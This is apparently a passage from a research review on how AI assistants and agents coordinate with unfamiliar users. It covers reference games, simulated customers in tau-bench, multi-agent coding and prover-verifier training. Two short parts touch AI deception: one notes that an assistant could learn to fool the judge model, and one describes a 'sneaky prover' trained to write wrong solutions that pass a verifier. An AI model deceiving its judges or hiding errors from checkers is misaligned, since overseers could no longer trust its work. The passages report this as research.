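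The Minecraft trial doesn't test this proposal directly. The researchers compared AssistanceZero with imitation, which is only the first stage of the usual training, because they saw no easy way to apply the feedback stage. For instance, a judge would struggle to say whether moving left was more helpful than moving up.

The method may not carry over easily. The designers had a collection of complete blueprints and could calculate exactly how much each block helped. The researchers also define the goal as fixed from the start, but a user who asks for help with an essay may not have a complete goal in mind, and may change it after seeing a draft.

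How well the helper works also depends on its model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that a helper that misunderstands how people communicate could do badly with them. In their tests, most helpers reduced the work of simulated people they hadn't trained with, but helpers trained with near-perfect planners did worst. In a chat version, the assistant could learn to suit a language model's idea of a user. It could also learn to fool the model that judges the result, so an incentive to deceive the user might become an incentive to deceive the judge.

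The amount of computation is another obstacle. The reported training settings amount to about 8 million moves with 100 simulated continuations each, or roughly 800 million continuations. The researchers could run this many because their simulator is about 100 times as fast as Minecraft. In a chat version, even a single simulated exchange would require one language model to write a message and another to reply.

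## Assistants and agents with users they have not met

The Minecraft helper inferred a person's goal from the blocks they placed and broke. Chat assistants and coding agents have to infer much of what their users want from language, and most of those users are strangers. These systems therefore face some of the same problems as a Hanabi bot or an Overcooked agent with a new partner, and researchers have begun to test them on these problems directly.

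### Names that two partners settle on

People who keep mentioning the same thing soon find a shorter name for it. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, give the example of a patient being nursed at home. At first the patient describes a medicine by its purpose and its small blue bottle, but a week later they just ask for their "back meds". Only the patient and that nurse share this convention, so a new nurse might not know which bottle the patient means.

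Psychologists study such conventions with repeated reference games. A speaker and a listener see the same pictures in different orders. The speaker describes one, the listener guesses which one it is, and both learn whether the guess was right. Each picture comes up several times, and as the game goes on, people's descriptions usually get shorter, keep the same words and cause fewer mistakes. The listener's guess also shows what they took the message to mean, a test that the studies of Hanabi players' opinions lacked.

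Hua and Artzi tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, using records of 54 games between people, with no live participants. When the models were speakers, with GPT-4 as the listener, none of them shortened its messages unprompted. Three wrote longer messages as the game went on, and the other two mostly repeated their first description of each picture. When told directly to be briefer, three of the five did shorten their messages, but they kept changing their words, so the listener had to interpret a new description each time. Only very detailed instructions, such as to reuse words from earlier messages, led models to shorten their messages and keep their wording consistent, as people do.

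The models did better as listeners. When the pictures appeared only once, at the start, GPT-4 and Claude chose correctly every time by the end of the game. But each picture kept the same label throughout this version, so the models could have matched new descriptions to old ones without looking at the pictures.

### GPT-5 with people and with itself

Newer models show a more complicated pattern. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had 109 students play with each other or with GPT-5, without telling them which. The researchers also had copies of GPT-5 play together. The pictures were ten tangrams (figures made of simple shapes). Each came up five times, and the partners took turns as speaker.

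| Pair | Accuracy, first time through the pictures | Accuracy, fifth time | Words per description, fifth time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | 30 |

Pairs of the same kind of player did well and mixed pairs did badly, which looks like the difference between self-play and cross-play. People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to list the shapes and their positions. When a person was listening, GPT-5 was also not reliably more likely to reuse words from a description that had worked than from one that had failed.

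In a second experiment, with 142 people, the researchers told one version of GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages very short and shorten them further during the game. Messages in its games with people were then about as short as those in games between people, but the mixed pairs were still less accurate and reused fewer words than human pairs. Long messages were therefore not the main problem. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the figures in similar ways from the start. "Leaping dancer" helps only if the listener can see a dancer in the same triangles. The students also may not have realised that they needed to explain more, since 59 per cent of those who played with this version thought it was human.

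It is less clear whether the copies of GPT-5 had formed conventions with each other. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing real pairs with artificial ones. They made each artificial pair by matching one player's messages about a tangram with messages about the same tangram from a player in another pair, at a similar stage of the game. These two players had never played together, so that could not explain any words they shared.

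Among people, real pairs shared more words than artificial pairs, and the gap grew during the game. Among copies of GPT-5, nearly all the words matched in both real and artificial pairs, with no significant difference between the two. The copies used the same words because the model tends to describe a figure the same way whoever its partner is. They also used about 129 words per round, compared with about 21 in the recorded games between people.

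The copies in the experiment by Jones and colleagues still learned something, because their accuracy rose from 56 to 99 per cent. One explanation that fits both studies is that the copies shared the same wording from the start and learned from feedback which figure each description referred to. A human partner would not start with the same wording.

### When the partners can ask questions

Conversation should help a person and an AI work together, because a confused listener can ask what the speaker meant. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) let partners exchange as many messages as they liked while putting 12 pictures of baskets in order. Each pair did this four times, with the same partner as the speaker throughout. The study had 89 pairs, covering every combination of people and GPT-5.2, and measured accuracy, shared wording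 and what people thought of their partners.

Pairs of people started at 80 per cent accuracy and ended above 90 per cent. When a person described the baskets to GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other combination and did not improve, even though these pairs exchanged the most words. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85 per cent and then fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The model kept adding new words to its descriptions and sometimes went through the baskets in the wrong order. Some people asked it to clarify, then seemed to give up. On a five-point scale, people rated human partners between 4.25 and 4.88 for capability, helpfulness and adaptability, and rated GPT-5.2 below 3.

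The model probably did worse because the researchers turned off its reasoning to get quick replies and because it could not look back at the pictures from earlier rounds, though it still had the conversation. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) kept the earlier pictures available and corrected the code. In this follow-up, pairs of GPT-5.2 copies and pairs of GPT-5.5 copies were highly accurate, so the missing pictures may explain some of the earlier decline.

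The copies still used too many words. When prompted to be informative but concise, pairs averaged about 1,250 words a round with GPT-5.2 and 710 with GPT-5.5. An explicit instruction to shorten repeated descriptions cut this by 63 and 76 per cent respectively. GPT-5.5 then ended up using labels such as "tall cylinder" and was 97.5 per cent accurate. These models can evidently produce short, stable names, but the general instruction to be concise did not lead them to do so. The follow-up included no people, so it doesn't show whether a person would have understood the labels.

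### Training models to build on what the partner knows

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a character mentions something again in fewer words. They used these to make two kinds of training example for a language model. One was meant to teach the model to prefer the shorter phrase for later mentions. The other was meant to teach it to prefer the full phrase at the first mention, so that it wouldn't use a nickname before its partner could understand it.

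The models were also tested on a game that used words instead of pictures. The speaker had to describe one of four household items without naming any of them, and each item came up six times. Over a game, the trained version of Gemma shortened its messages by 26 per cent and the trained version of Llama by 14 per cent. The untrained versions often made theirs longer.

In one game, the items were a bowl, a butter dish, dishes and a kettle. The table shows how the trained Gemma described two of them.

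| Round | Butter dish | Kettle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The small, square, white thing that holds the yellow stuff | The metal thing with the handle that you put water in |
| 2 | The square, white thing that holds the yellow food | The metal pot with the handle |
| 3 | The square, white thing that holds the yellow food | The pot that you put water in |
| 4 | The square, white thing | The pot |
| 5 | The square thing | The pot with the handle |
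| 6 | The square thing that holds the yellow food | The pot |

In round 1, the listener can identify each item from the description alone. By round 4, Gemma calls the kettle just "the pot", which could puzzle a newcomer because a bowl or a butter dish might also be called a pot. The listener, though, has already learned that the metal pot with a handle is the kettle. Gemma first compares the bowl's size with the plates and the pot, but from round 4 it calls the bowl only "the round thing". Plates are round too, so this phrase works mainly because of the earlier rounds. The listener chose correctly every time. Gemma shortened its descriptions less steadily than people usually do, since it brought back details it had already dropped.

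The listener in these games was another model, GPT-4o mini. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with human listeners in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. During training, a speaker model writes four descriptions of a picture, and a listener model tries to identify the picture from each one. The speaker then learns to prefer the shortest description that worked over any that were longer or failed. For example, if descriptions of 12, 9 and 6 words succeed and one of 3 words fails, the speaker learns to prefer the 6-word description.

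About 120 people then played as listeners. Over the course of a game, the trained speaker's messages became 41 per cent shorter with photographs and 29 per cent shorter with tangrams, while listeners' accuracy rose in both cases. By the last round, people responded faster to this speaker than to models that had not been trained to be brief. Training that rewarded only success made messages longer, and training that rewarded only brevity reduced accuracy almost to chance in a test with a model as the listener.

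This result is more encouraging for mixed pairs than the GPT-5 experiments, and it shows that practice with a simulated partner can produce conventions that people understand. The listener model had learned from captions written by people and did not change while the speaker trained, so the two models had little opportunity to develop a private code. But the task was easier than in the GPT-5 experiments, because it used four pictures instead of ten and people only had to listen, so the speaker never had to understand a name that a person had invented.

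The human standard in these studies also needs careful interpretation. Hua and colleagues excluded the 35.5 per cent of human speakers who kept changing their descriptions, because they had probably misread the instructions. Vaduguru and colleagues found that 9 of 30 human speakers describing photographs and 6 of 12 describing tangrams did the same. An assistant therefore can't assume that every user will settle on a name and keep it.

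### Simulated users and real ones

Developers usually test agents with simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a customer. They serve the same purpose as human proxies in Overcooked. A common test is τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. The simulated customer might want to return an order, and the agent has to ask for the details, follow company policy and change the records. The agent succeeds if the final records match the expected ones. Some tasks also require it to have told the customer what they needed to know.

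Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer. The highest rate was 77.8 per cent, an overestimate of about 14 percentage points.

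The simulated customers were easier to serve because they often began by giving a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, so the agent never had to find out what was missing. A real customer might begin by asking for help with a return and give only a first name. The table compares people's messages with GPT-4o's.

| Share of the customer's messages that were | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
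| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

More capable models were not reliably more realistic as simulated customers. The agent scored lower with four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models followed the task instructions badly. In a small trial, after the researchers told GPT-5 mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human but its overall resemblance to people fell.

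As a simulated user, GPT-5.1 also rated the agent far higher than people did on how human it seemed and on whether they would use it again.

Tests with a simulated customer can underestimate an agent on some tasks and overestimate it on others, and these errors partly cancel in the average. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They based the levels on how often GPT-4o had succeeded as the agent with another GPT-4o as the customer, from never to always, so the agent's average on these tasks was 50 per cent. With people in the United States as customers, its average was 45.2 per cent. But it succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time.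 Across the six levels, the typical error was 15 points.

Part of this pattern would probably appear even with a perfect simulation. The researchers sorted the tasks using only five runs each, and five failures in a row on a task may just be bad luck. New runs would then tend to go better, whoever played the customer.

The simulation also stood in for some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's typical error was 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. The Hanabi proxies had a similar limitation because they represented players from one website.

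Even the choice of simulated customer affects an agent's score. On the full set of 115 shop tasks, the same agent scored 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tested two agents with different simulated customers could easily mistake the effect of the customer for a difference between the agents.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) checks whether simulated users follow their instructions, since they sometimes give away information, invent facts or stop early. This can catch a faulty test, but a simulated customer may follow every instruction and still be more patient than a person. Some developers now also train agents with simulated users, so the problem affects training too. An agent that practises only with customers who volunteer their order numbers has little reason to learn to ask for them.

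### Sharing a job with an agent or a person

Two coding agents working on the same program have to make their changes fit together. Suppose one adds a discount to an online shop and the other adds a gift-wrapping charge. If both rewrite the function that calculates the total, each change may work alone but fail when combined with the other.

*CooperBench* (2026) tests pairs of agents on jobs where each agent adds a feature and the two features may conflict. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 25 per cent of cases, about half as often as a single agent that added both features. The single agent had more to do, so the lower success rate came from having to coordinate. In some of the successful cases, the agents divided up the roles, agreed who would use which resources, or negotiated, but they rarely did any of these. The benchmark measures task success and involves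 no people. Both models are more than a year old, so the success rates are probably out of date.

In *Collaborative Gym* (2024), a person and an agent share a task, and either can act or send a message at any time. Real users preferred the work of the best collaborative agents to that of agents working alone in 86 per cent of comparisons for travel plans, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for the related-work sections of research papers.

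The difference may come from what the second partner contributes. In the coding test, one agent could do the whole job, so a partner added little except the need to coordinate. A person planning a trip, however, knows things the agent doesn't, such as which museums they have already seen.

The preference rates don't show how well the person and the agent coordinated. A plan that includes the user's wishes will often beat one that ignores them, even if the conversation was clumsy. The comparison was also with an agent working alone, so it doesn't show whether the person would have done better, or finished sooner, without the agent.

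People may do most of the adapting when they share a task with an agent, as they sometimes did in Overcooked. The follow-up paper by Zeng and colleagues describes an experiment by Poelitz and colleagues (2026) in which people solved a puzzle with GPT-4.1. The model sometimes failed to clarify when asked, or kept relying on an assumption after it was corrected. People were more likely to adopt the model's names for things than it was to adopt theirs.

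### Work that people can check

Someone who hands a job to an agent also needs to tell whether the agent has done it properly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this with written solutions to problems. By "legibility" they mean reasoning that is clear and easy to check; roboticists use the word differently. Training a model only to reach correct answers made its solutions harder to check, as one might expect, since such training does not reward steps that help only the reader.

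Their method changes what the model is rewarded for. It repeats three kinds of training:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the helpful prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A sneaky prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts.

A verifier that had seen only honest work might accept anything that looked tidy. The sneaky prover's tricks train the verifier to find real mistakes, and the helpful prover then has to satisfy a stricter one.

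The researchers also asked people to check solutions under a time limit. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The improvement occurred even though the training had used only a small model as the reader, which resembles the later result with picture descriptions, where practice with a model listener also helped people. But the same training can produce a model whose errors are harder to notice, and a reader who sees only a clear, confident solution can't tell which kind of model wrote it.

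Agents add a further difficulty, because a user has to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. In the recent τ-bench trial by Zhou and colleagues, people judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 per cent of those counted as successes.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a fault in the benchmark, which accepts only one final state of the records even when another solution is reasonable. Other researchers have also found errors in its tasks and scoring. But some people may have missed real mistakes. Their screens showed the agent's actions in the company's systems, but a customer who has just read that their flight is booked may not check whether the entry has the wrong date. The trial can't separate these explanations, because nobody independently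 established which conversations had gone wrong. Researchers could test this more clearly by planting known errors in an agent's work, as with the sneaky prover, and counting how many its users find.
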